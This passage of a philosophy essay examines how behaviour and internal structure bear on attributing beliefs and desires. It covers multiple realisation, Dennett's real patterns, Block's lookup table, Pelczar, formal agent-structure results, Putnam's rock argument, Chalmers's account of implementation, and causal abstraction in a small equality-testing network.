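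A reductionist might also accept the long disjunction as a physical property. It applies to exactly the systems that have the belief, so it is just as general. Haug's argument is meant to answer this reply. Each item in the disjunction still describes particles and bonds, or charges and magnetic fields, so the explanation includes as much irrelevant detail as before.

### Whether multiple realisation is common

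All this assumes that multiple realisation occurs in the cases we care about. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers had made it look common by comparing minds coarsely and brains finely. If we say a hungry human and a hungry octopus are in the same mental state, we ignore large differences in how they look for food and what they do when they find it. We then count their brain states as different because of comparatively fine details. Neuroscientists compare brains less strictly, and identify corresponding areas in humans and monkeys although the two brains differ in many ways.

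Polger and Shapiro suspect that philosophers find multiple realisation obvious because they think of minds as programs, and a word processor plainly runs on different machines. They object that being able to describe thinking computationally does not show that the mind is a computer, since one can also describe digestion as a function from undigested to digested food, and nobody concludes that the stomach is a computer. Even if mental states are computational, they add, it is not obvious that different physical systems can realise the particular computations that brains perform.

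These doubts have much less force for the robot. Engineers can store the same map entry as charge or as magnetism, and can check that the rest of the robot uses it in the same way. For people the evidence is weaker. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions that implanted silicon chips might one day realise memory, but whether this would be the same kind of memory depends on how finely we sort memories. Polger and Shapiro conclude only that nobody can take the multiple realisation argument for granted.

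### Neuroscience on a games console

A simple computer chip is a good test case for explaining behaviour from the parts up, because every connection in it is known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 switching transistors and their connections accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

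One method copies the study of brain damage. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games draw a first frame | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

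The 186 transistors help to perform simple operations, such as adding two binary digits. None is specialised for Donkey Kong, although a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some were "Donkey Kong transistors". The result for these three games probably would not carry over to others.

Recording the chip's activity also gave misleading results. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though the five that Jonas and Kording show have no direct connection with that brightness. Jonas and Kording then used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. The test correctly indicated that the registers, which hold the numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, where results collect. In the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

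The chip's behaviour can be explained from its parts. The simulation produces the games from nothing but transistors and their connections, and electrical engineers can explain how transistors make up an adder and how adders help to make up an arithmetic unit. But the methods did not explain what the transistors were doing together. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them, and that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was executing. They also warn against generalising too quickly to brains, which are noisier and have many types of cell, although they see little reason to think the methods would do better there.

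Disabling a transistor is an intervention, and "with this transistor stuck on, Donkey Kong does not start" is a true causal claim, though not a very informative one. The engineer learned more from rewriting the robot's map entry because she already knew which charges made up the entry and which other parts of the robot read it.

### Functional analyses and mechanisms

Jonas and Kording's standard for understanding a processor includes knowing what each module does and which area of the chip does it. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver would ask the same of psychology. In a 2011 paper, they argue that a functional analysis is an incomplete description of a mechanism. If we say that the robot has a store of locations that its route planner reads, we are committed to the robot having parts that store and read them. If the robot instead runs from a giant lookup table, the analysis is false, however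 well it predicts the robot's behaviour. We complete a true analysis by finding out which parts are involved and how they work. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor similarly treats an analysis as mechanistic once it assigns the sub-tasks to components.

Daniel Weiskopf replied in the same year that a functional explanation can be complete as it stands. Good psychological models explain in the ordinary sense, because they show how behaviour would change if an inner state were different. But the items in a model need not match distinct parts of the brain. If the robot spread each location over a thousand memory cells, and every cell helped to store many locations, no part of the robot would be the entry for the cup. We could still use a model with such an entry to predict correctly where the robot would go if the entry were different.

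Piccinini and Craver can answer that a thousand cells are still parts, and that a mechanism does not have to divide into neatly separate parts. This narrows the dispute considerably, since both sides need the functional analysis to be true of what goes on inside. Causal abstraction is one way of making that requirement precise. They still disagree about whether learning how the cells work would improve the explanation of the trip to the kitchen or would answer a different question. The processor example suggests that, at least sometimes, it would answer a different question. Electrical engineers know several ways to build an adder. Learning which one a chip contains would not change their explanation of why it adds correctly, though it would matter if they wanted to know why the chip fails when it overheats.

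### What an architecture adds

Several functional explanations may fit the same behaviour at the middle of Marr's three levels, that of algorithm and representation. Cooper and Peebles cite a diagnosis experiment whose results three different models fit equally well. They argue that Marr's levels don't determine which explanation to choose until a cognitive architecture limits what a model may contain.

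Cooper and Peebles often criticise Bayesian psychology, which treats thinking as approximately ideal reasoning with probabilities. Some Bayesians have proposed that people approximate the ideal by sampling possible answers. Cooper and Peebles object that this names a class of algorithms without describing the mechanisms that do the sampling or their limits. The ACT-R architecture has fixed rules for how memories become more or less active, and these apply to every task, so a modeller using it has less freedom to add a kind of forgetting to suit one experiment. Cooper and Peebles also point out that we need to ask why the mind has a working memory at all before we can sensibly ask why it has the capacity it does. Marr's account of vision already divided the work among stages, and he gave computational descriptions of components such as the retina.

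Physical evidence can still correct a theory of this kind. ACT-R originally had one store for both the current goal and the current state of the problem. Brain imaging linked changes in the goal to the anterior cingulate and changes in the problem state to part of the parietal cortex, so the architecture's developers split the store in two. The imaging results were useful because the developers already had a functional theory to compare them with. By contrast, an automated comparison of many imaging studies distinguished studies of "attention" from studies of "executive" function 64% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Cooper and Peebles note that even a perfect score would show only where in the brain something happens, not how.

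An architecture can narrow the choice only if we have good reason to accept it. Cooper and Peebles concede that ACT-R leaves some brain regions without any module, and that an architecture does not usually determine exactly how people perform a task. They also claim that beliefs, goals and similar states have effects, but call this perhaps "more an article of faith than an empirical fact".

### Whether beliefs have a level of their own

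Many philosophers divide the mind into a personal level, which includes beliefs, desires and conscious experiences, and a subpersonal level, which includes processes such as detecting edges in an image. A related rule for functional analyses is that the parts must be less intelligent than the whole, since otherwise we would be explaining intelligence by intelligence. Figdor rejects this rule. Planets and the nuclei of their atoms both rotate, and nobody considers that circular. She also cites a 1981 model of learning in which whole animals make predictions, and which its inventors suggested might also apply to groups of neurons. If she is right, describing a state as a prediction or a memory does not tell us whether it belongs to a person or to one of the person's parts.

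Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, goes further and denies that there is a personal level. He lists twelve features that philosophers have taken to mark it, including that its states are conscious, belong to the whole person and make actions reasonable. But a list of special features is not enough to establish a level. Statues and train cars differ in many ways, and nobody thinks that there is a statue level of reality. Rupert finds that successful models of intelligent behaviour combine supposedly personal states with supposedly subpersonal ones. A good model of the robot's path, for instance, might include its belief about the cup, its desire to fetch it, and a correction for wheel slip.

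Rupert objects to philosophers who set aside scientific findings about the mind as merely subpersonal, though he does not deny that beliefs and desires exist and thinks our best models will quite likely include them. Some of these philosophers answer that cognitive science's job is to explain capacities, such as perceiving or reasoning, that we already know people have. Rupert replies that scientists build models to fit data such as response times, and he finds no evidence that they prefer a worse-fitting model because it accounts for a capacity known in advance. He allows that thinking about capacities helps scientists design experiments, so everyday psychology still has some influence on which data they collect.

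None of this undermines the case for functional explanation. Fodor, a leading defender of the special sciences, also thought the distinction between a person's states and states of the nervous system was irrelevant to cognitive psychology. Rupert's argument is more of a problem for those who think beliefs and desires make sense of what people do without competing with scientific accounts of its causes. To answer Davidson's question of which reason the robot acted on, we still have to find out what was controlling it.

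## What behaviour alone can show about beliefs and desires

A robot's owner has watched it fetch cups from the kitchen, and go to the study instead when it had just seen someone carry the cup there, but she has never looked inside it. Daniel Dennett thinks that enough behaviour of this kind can justify saying that a system has beliefs and desires, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. Ned Block thinks the mechanism matters too, because a machine could behave like an intelligent person without having any intelligence.

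### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out a robot's movements from its electrical charges, its motors and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that its parts do what their designers meant them to do, so we predict that pressing the "dock" button will send it to its dock. From the intentional stance, we treat the robot as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. The intentional stance takes the least work but leads to the most errors, since the robot might break down or its program might be less than rational.

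*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates the stances with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next step. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on, and with any other number it will be off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid, so predictions from the physical stance are never wrong. But some groups of cells hold together, such as the five-cell "glider", which moves diagonally across the grid. We can predict a good deal by considering only gliders and the "eaters" that destroy them, as long as no debris gets in the way.

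In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer from gliders and eaters and have it play chess. The computer would take up about 10¹³ cells. An onlooker who realised that it was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good move, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

### Beliefs as patterns

Dennett thinks that beliefs are real because describing people in terms of beliefs compresses the description of what they do. He explains compression with a printed frame of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, apart from some random errors. Listing the dots one at a time takes 900 bits, but if there are few errors, it is shorter to state the rule and list the exceptions. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not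 anyone has found that description.

Similarly, a complete record of the robot's movements over a month would be enormous, but most of its trips would follow from a short description, for example that it wants to fetch a cup when asked and believes the cup is where it last saw one. Dennett calls his view "mild realism" and compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no use. In an earlier, more pragmatic passage, quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he says that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not they can have thoughts or desires, because the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict them.

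The compression test is easy to pass. The machine described earlier visits the kitchen every hour because of a timer. As long as the cups stay there, "it wants cups and believes they are in the kitchen" is much shorter than a list of its movements. But "it goes to the kitchen every hour" is shorter still, and remains true if someone moves the cups. Dennett could reasonably reply that we should credit a system with beliefs only if simpler descriptions do worse. However, the machine's past movements may not show which description is better. We may also need to know what it would do if someone moved the cups, even if no one ever does.

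### Whether a pattern can be a cause

Some readers took Dennett to mean that beliefs have no causal powers. He replies in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has thereby found a causal power, a difference in the world that makes a later difference. He says we can test for this by manipulating variables. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing the sign's meaning would affect the crowd more than changing its colour.

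The meaning of the restaurant's sign does seem to cause the crowd, but the experimenter learns this by changing the sign. Prediction alone would not have been enough, because a state can predict behaviour perfectly without affecting it. For example, when the same camera writes a robot's map entry and steers its wheels, the map entry can predict the robot's path without influencing it. The restaurant experiment shows that the crowd depends on what the sign means to people who read it, but not that each reader has a separate inner state that we could call the belief in a free lunch.

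Whether the pattern can cause the robot's trip to the kitchen also depends on what the pattern consists of. If it consists of the robot's behaviour, the trip is part of the pattern, so the pattern doesn't cause it. But Dennett also says that talk of beliefs measures "a reality diffused in the behavioral dispositions of the brain", and something in the brain can cause a trip. On this reading, a claim about what someone believes is partly a claim about what is inside them, though a fairly weak one.

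Jerry Fodor made the more demanding claim that beliefs are real only if the brain contains something like a sentence for each of them. Dennett thinks this might be true but that tidy behaviour is poor evidence for it. To show why, he printed a second set of dots in blurred clusters, then repeatedly picked a narrow strip at random and recoloured all its dots to match the majority. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges, much like those from the exact rule, although nothing in the process specified a sharp edge.

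### Rival interpretations of the same behaviour

Two interpreters can find different patterns in the same behaviour. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who each attribute a different set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her well and blame their errors on noise, but they err on different occasions, and may disagree even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks there could be no further fact about which of them has identified her real beliefs, even after one wins an important bet on what she does. Donald Davidson also accepted that more than one interpretation can fit, but he compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, two scales that never really disagree, whereas Dennett thinks rival interpretations can differ in substance.

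The problem can arise even when both interpretations predict the same choices. Suppose the robot has time to search only one room. On one interpretation, it is 80% confident that the cup is in the kitchen and 20% confident that it is in the study, and values finding the cup at 1 in either room. On another, it thinks the rooms are equally likely, but values finding the cup at 1.6 in the kitchen and 0.4 in the study.

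| | Value of searching the kitchen | Value of searching the study |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, no preference between rooms | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Undecided, prefers kitchen cups | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |

If the robot's choices depend only on these products, we cannot tell from them which interpretation is right. We could rule out the second by making the sensible assumption that a cup is worth the same wherever the robot finds it, but that assumption does not come from the robot's behaviour.

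*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises a worry about David Chalmers's proposal for "thought logging", which would turn an AI system's internal processes into a running record of its beliefs, desires and other attitudes. If incompatible sets of attitudes fit the system equally well, there may be no single record to recover. The argument assumes interpretivism, the view that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation of it says they are. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation. Someone who instead identifies beliefs by their functional role can look for more evidence inside the system. If one number stored in a robot changes with what its camera sees and another only with what its owner asks for, we have some reason to call the first a degree of belief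 and the second a strength of desire.

### Which beliefs people choose to mention

Even when several attributions are true, people find some of them much more natural than others. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people animations of a player who has to find keys in closed boxes, unlock doors and reach a treasure chest. After each animation, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to make each one.

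The researchers compared these rankings with those of a computer model that scored each statement on accuracy, informativity and causal relevance. A statement's accuracy was the probability that it was true, given what the player had done. Its informativity was how much a listener would learn from it if they could see the scene but had drawn no conclusions from the player's moves. To measure causal relevance, the model calculated how likely the player was to act differently if the statement were made false, and to act as observed if it were made true. It also took into account how probable the belief was beforehand. If the player walks to box 1, "The player believes that box 2 is empty" may be almost certainly true, but it explains the walk less well than "The player thinks that there is a blue key in box 1".

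| Factors in the model | Correlation with people's average rankings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativity | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativity | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.82 |

A model based on causal relevance alone did almost as well as one that used all three factors. This fits Davidson's view that the "because" in everyday explanations is causal. The result is not decisive, however, because the causal relevance model often agreed with the one based on accuracy and informativity (their correlation was 0.81). Ying and colleagues also chose only plausible statements, so that participants would not just pick out the true ones. And the model assumes that the player acts more or less rationally on its beliefs. The experiment is therefore evidence about which explanations people prefer, not about whether those explanations are correct.

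### Block's lookup table

Suppose the robot runs for 50 steps and receives one of 100 possible inputs at each step. There are 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible input histories. An engineer with unlimited time could write a table that lists a suitable wheel command for each history and for each shorter history along the way (which adds only about 1% more entries). At each step, the robot would look up its history so far and carry out the listed command. It would behave exactly like a robot with a map and a planner, including going to the study if it had seen someone take the cup there. No such table could exist in practice, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

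Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine of this kind that holds typed conversations. Its programmers list every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins like the current one and types the next sentence. Block roughly estimates, on assumptions he admits are arbitrary, that the programmers would have to consider 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences. He thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers have already thought of every clever thing it says. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

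Block's view need not be prejudice against minds unlike ours, since he would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently. He claims only that some kinds of processing don't count. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not the nature of its inner processes. If Block's machine can give whatever replies an intelligent person might give, it is hard to see how this could be so unless linguistic behaviour includes more than the replies.

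Block argues against the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. An imaginary counterexample is enough for that, so it doesn't matter that his machine's size makes it physically impossible, or nearly so. But the size does limit what the example can show about real systems. If an actual robot copes well with a very wide range of situations, we can be sure that it isn't using a complete table, so its behaviour is still good evidence that something more interesting than table lookup is going on inside.

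### Pelczar's case for the lookup table

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that the lookup table would have beliefs and desires after all. In his version, a computer replaces someone's brain and works through a vast set of spreadsheets. For each possible sensory input, the open sheet gives a motor output and the number of the sheet to open next. The machine can therefore respond differently to the same input on different occasions, as someone who learns would. Pelczar holds that a system has the same beliefs and desires as a person if it has the same input-output properties as that person's brain. These are the states of the brain's sensory and motor surfaces and the dispositions that connect them. Because they belong to the brain and not to the body, a paralysed person can still have beliefs. (He treats consciousness separately.)

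His causal argument has two premises:

1. Our cognitive features are those primarily responsible for the behaviour, and the dispositions to behave, that we take as evidence of a mind.
2. The features primarily responsible for these are input-output features of our brains.

Our cognitive features are therefore input-output features. Pelczar uses "primarily responsible" to mean that these features are typically the immediate causes of the behaviour and directly sustain the dispositions.

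Much of this argument depends on the word "immediate". In the ordinary robot, the map entry lies between the camera and the wheels, and changing it changes the robot's path. The entry is a cause even if, as Pelczar would rightly say, it changes the path only by changing which wheel commands follow which camera images. Explaining a wheel command by a disposition to give that command after a certain image also looks rather like explaining sleep by opium's dormitive virtue. Pelczar recognises that one might locate beliefs deeper in the brain, but thinks that anyone who does so should give a good reason.

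According to the evolutionary argument, natural selection favoured brains mainly for their cognitive properties, such as memory and planning. It also favoured them mainly for their input-output properties, which dispose bodies to behave in advantageous ways. So cognitive properties are input-output properties. But natural selection could have favoured memory for its effects on behaviour even if remembering where food is consists in keeping an inner record of it. Pelczar accepts that the argument doesn't rule this out, and that cognition might have as much to do with how brains produce advantageous behaviour as with the fact that they produce it.

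Much therefore depends on whether anyone can say what the table lacks. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that the table's responses are all fixed in advance, so its earlier states don't shape its later ones in the right way. Pelczar answers that which sheet is open depends on what has happened so far. He adds that he would still have beliefs if a demon had listed every possible state of his brain before he was born, and moved his brain from one state to the next by following the list. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that intelligence has to avoid searches that grow exponentially. For Pelczar this is only a matter of efficiency, just as warm-blooded animals still control their temperature even though they use more energy to do it than cold-blooded ones.

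Pelczar is less convincing about reasoning. When someone infers from a rooster's crowing that the sun is about to rise, one belief depends on another. Pelczar says that the table's input-output states can depend on one another in the same way. He suggests that inference might consist in believing the conclusion in all similar situations where one believes the premises. But two effects of one cause can also meet this condition. In the spreadsheet machine, the open sheet produces both the disposition to act as if the rooster is crowing and the disposition to act as if the sun is about to rise. Neither disposition produces the other. Pelczar might reply that the same is true of our own beliefs, but that would be a surprising discovery about us.

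### Does agent-like behaviour require an agent-like structure?

Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and John Wentworth took up the question in 2022. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) divides an agent-like structure into three parts: a model of the world that improves with observation, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to select among those results. These correspond roughly to beliefs, practical reasoning and desires.

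A lookup table can behave like an agent with none of these parts, but it is not a direct counterexample to the conjecture, which allows the agent-like structure to be in the program's causal history or in whatever process selected the program. Block's programmers, for example, needed beliefs about conversation and a good deal of planning to pick out the sensible strings from all the possible ones. Block notes that such a table could come into existence by chance, so the conjecture would have to be about what is overwhelmingly likely. The conjecture also risks becoming trivial, because if natural selection counts as agent-like, then every insect with a fixed routine has an agent in its history.

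Altair suggests ways to exclude tables without looking at their history. One could run many programs in a wide range of environments and keep only those that do well and have short descriptions. The number of rows in a table grows exponentially with time, so a short program that does equally well must contain some compressed version of the table's behaviour. One could also add new environments for which a finite table has no rows. The environments have to be varied, because a program that always follows the left-hand wall can solve any maze that has no loops. Altair hopes to prove that a program of a given length, which has run for a given time and performed at a given level, must have at least a certain amount of agent structure. Altair says this is not yet a mathematical conjecture, because "agent structure" still lacks a definition.

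### Three formal results

Other researchers have asked narrower questions and proved or calculated definite answers. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's stances into a statistical comparison. They describe a "device" by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behaviour alone, the probability that it is an agent rather than a device.

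Suppose the household robot's owner puts the cup in ten different spots spread over four rooms, and the robot goes to the right room each time. One hypothesis is that the robot is a device that follows a table listing one room for each spot. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, such tables, and only one fits the observed trips, so if all the tables are equally likely, the probability of those trips is about one in a million. The other hypothesis is that the robot is an agent that wants the cup and goes to the right room 90% of the time. It would then make all ten trips correctly with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If we started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, "agent" is now about 366,000 times as probable as "device". This result depends on the starting probabilities and on which goals and tables we considered. It shows which description fits better but doesn't rule out the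 device, since the one table that fits would produce exactly the same trips.

In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. If an engineer swapped the robot's wheel cables, so that the command for "left" turned it right, an agent would start giving different commands, whereas the machine on a timer would drive into a wall. To apply the definition, we need a causal model with suitable variables and knowledge of how the system would respond to changes in the effects of its actions. This test is stricter than watching the robot on an ordinary day, but a large enough lookup table might still pass it, since it would have entries for histories in which the robot gives the command for "left" and sees the room swing the wrong way.

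A 2025 theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues comes closest to showing that a capable agent must have something like beliefs. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent must be able to pursue any goal made up of a limited number of steps, and must succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then recover an approximate model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The model's error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the length of the goals the agent can handle. The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals.

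In the proof, we offer the agent a choice of goals. Suppose the hall door opens on 70% of attempts. We ask the robot to make 100 attempts and get through either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and we arrange the task so that its first move shows which goal it has chosen. If *k* is 50, a good agent will aim for more than 50. If *k* is 90, it will aim for at most 90. It will switch when *k* is around 70, so we can infer the probability that the door opens from its choices.

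This procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it would work equally well on a lookup table that made the same choices. The theorem shows that the information is in the system, but not that the system keeps it in a separate store that a planner reads, as Altair's definition requires. A post from March 2026 describes language models as lookup tables of shallow circuits, which perform only a few steps of computation. On this view, a model might contain many small routines and no general planner. This need not conflict with the theorem, even for a model that met its conditions, because we could work out from the model's choices how often the hall door opens, though no single circuit recorded it.

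## When a physical system implements a functional organisation

Lewis's definition of the robot's belief begins "there are three states such that", but it doesn't specify what counts as a state. A pattern of charge in a memory chip surely counts, but it is less clear whether we should accept a state that lumps together a million unrelated conditions of the whole robot. If any grouping counts, states with the right connections might exist almost anywhere, and functionalists would have to attribute beliefs to things that plainly have none.

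Functionalists need an account of implementation, the relation between an abstract organisation (such as a machine table or a program) and a physical system that has it. The account should rule out rocks but allow brains and robots of different makes.

### Putnam's rock

Putnam did much to launch functionalism but later turned against it. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, that is, every machine that a finite machine table can describe, like Block's Coke machine. Chalmers sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

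The simplest case is an automaton with no inputs or outputs that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam argues that a rock's complete physical state never repeats exactly, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks always affect it. If so, the rock passes through a different range of states in each minute from 12:00 to 12:04. We can then group the first and third ranges as A and the second and fourth as B, so that the rock alternates between A and B as the automaton does.

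| Time | Range of physical states | Group | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | s₁ | a | A |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | s₂ | b | B |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | s₃ | a | A |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | s₄ | b | B |

The rock counts as being in state a when it is in s₁ or s₃, and in state b when it is in s₂ or s₄. It therefore goes through a, b, a, b, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B. To match an automaton that goes through A, B, C, A, we would group s₁ with s₄ instead. If having a certain belief only required implementing some automaton of this kind, the rock would have that belief.

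Chalmers objects that the rock does not obey the automaton's rules. He doesn't rely on the obvious objection that "s₁ or s₃" is not a natural state, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

A rule such as "A leads to B" covers what would happen whenever the system was in state A, however it got there. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:01, it might have gone from s₁ into some state other than s₂, and nothing in Putnam's grouping would make that state count as b. The automaton may also have rules that this run never used, such as "C leads to D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. The rock therefore matches only a record of one run, not the automaton's full set of rules.

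### Clocks, dials and records

Chalmers points out that a fairly simple system avoids both objections. It needs a clock, which steps through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We let the successive clock steps stand for A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1. When it is at 2, the first step stands for C, the second for D, and so on. So if the system were in a state standing for C, it would go on to one standing for D. By this method, any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs.

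He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Each can only go through a fixed sequence of states from its starting point, whereas a person would have acted differently if things around her had been different.

For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam made the weaker claim that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them. This would still be a problem for functionalists, because having a functional organisation would then amount to behaving in a certain way, and functionalism would reduce to behaviourism. A clock and a dial can't establish this claim, because they go through the same steps whatever the input.

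But a system that keeps a complete record of its inputs can pass the test. Each input history leaves it in a different state, which we can map to the state the automaton would have reached after the same history. Chalmers compares two machines that always output zero, one of which first works out whether the number it received is prime. If we give the other machine a dial and a record of its past inputs, it also counts as testing for primes by this standard.

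### States with separate parts

Chalmers's remedy is to use combinatorial-state automata, whose states have parts. Each state is a list of values, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and the rules give the next value of each part from the current values of the parts and the inputs. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each part, and the rules must hold for every combination of values.

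A simple automaton for the robot might have one part for the cup's location (kitchen or study) and another for the goal (fetch the cup or recharge). The robot implements it only if changing either part while leaving the other alone has the right result. A record of inputs in each region would not be enough, because each region would continue from its own record regardless of the other. If an engineer combined the first region's record from one day with the second region's record from another, the next state would usually be wrong.

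This also better explains what Block's lookup table lacks. The table tracks only the history so far. It has no part that an engineer could change to make the robot believe the cup is in the study while leaving everything else the same.

Chalmers admits that his account is still slightly too lenient. If every region copied the contents of all the others at every step, we could again find a suitable mapping. With three regions, each would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. No real system could do this, but he thinks that even an imaginary one shouldn't count as an implementation. He suggests requiring one uniform mechanism behind each rule, but doesn't say exactly what "uniform" means.

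The account may also be too strict. Computers with virtual memory move a value between addresses and keep a pointer to its current one, so no fixed region holds it. But we can't drop the requirement of separate regions entirely. If any condition of the whole system could count as the value of a part, then whatever implemented an automaton without parts would also implement the corresponding automaton with parts. We need a weaker kind of independence, especially for neural networks, which often spread one piece of information over many units.

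### Causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) replaces regions with a condition on interventions. It describes both the physical system and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism that determines each variable's value from the values of others. A detailed model of the robot might have a variable for every memory cell and motor, while a simple one might have only three, for location, goal and destination.

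The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention *i* that we are considering:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

- L is the low-level model, with its cells and motors, and H is the high-level model, with its location, goal and destination.
- *i* is an intervention on the low-level model, such as setting certain cells to certain charges, and Lᵢ is the low-level model after that change.
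- Run works out the value of every variable in a model, starting from those that depend on nothing else.
- τ (tau) translates low-level values into high-level ones. For example, it might translate a pattern of charge as "location: study".
- ω (omega) translates interventions, so ω(i) might be "set the location to study", and H_ω(i) is the high-level model after that change.

We must get the same result whether we change the charges, let the robot run and translate the outcome, or translate the change first and then run the simple model. Suppose the engineer changes the memory entry from "kitchen" to "study". The simple model then gives the study as the destination. If the robot also goes to the study, the equation holds for this intervention. If a direct link from the camera takes it to the kitchen anyway, the equation fails, and so does the claim that the entry plays the role of the location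 in the simple model.

### Three equality tests in a small network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have used to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that either both contain matching objects or neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, though chimpanzees and young children need some help from symbols.

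A circuit can solve the task with three equality tests. Its first inner variable, B₁, is 1 if the first two inputs are the same and 0 otherwise. B₂ does the same for the other two inputs. The output, C, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

The network has four inputs (x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1), two hidden layers of four units, and an output unit, and any unit whose total would be negative gives 0 instead. In the first hidden layer, two units compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Both give 0 if the inputs match, and otherwise one of them gives 1. The other two units do the same for x₃ and x₄. If *p* is the sum of the first two units and *q* the sum of the other two, the rest of the network computes:

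Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99 × (p + q))

If the sign before 0.99 were plus instead of minus, the network would give the wrong answer when neither pair matches. We translate a Y of 0 as C = 1, meaning "yes, the pairs are alike", and any positive Y as C = 0.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matches | Differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
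| Differs | Matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Differs | Differs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This shows only that the network and the circuit give the same answers. To test whether the first two hidden units play the role of B₁, we can use an interchange intervention, which sets a component to the value it would have had on another input.

We first run the network on 1, 0, 0, 0. The first two hidden units have the values 1 and 0, Y is 0.01, and the answer is "no". We then run it on the same input but force these two units to 0 and 0, the values they would have on the input 0, 0, 1, 0. This makes *p* and *q* both 0, so Y is 0 and the answer changes to "yes". In the circuit, the matching intervention sets B₁ to 1. B₂ is already 1, so C becomes 1. The network behaves as if its first two inputs matched, although they still differ.

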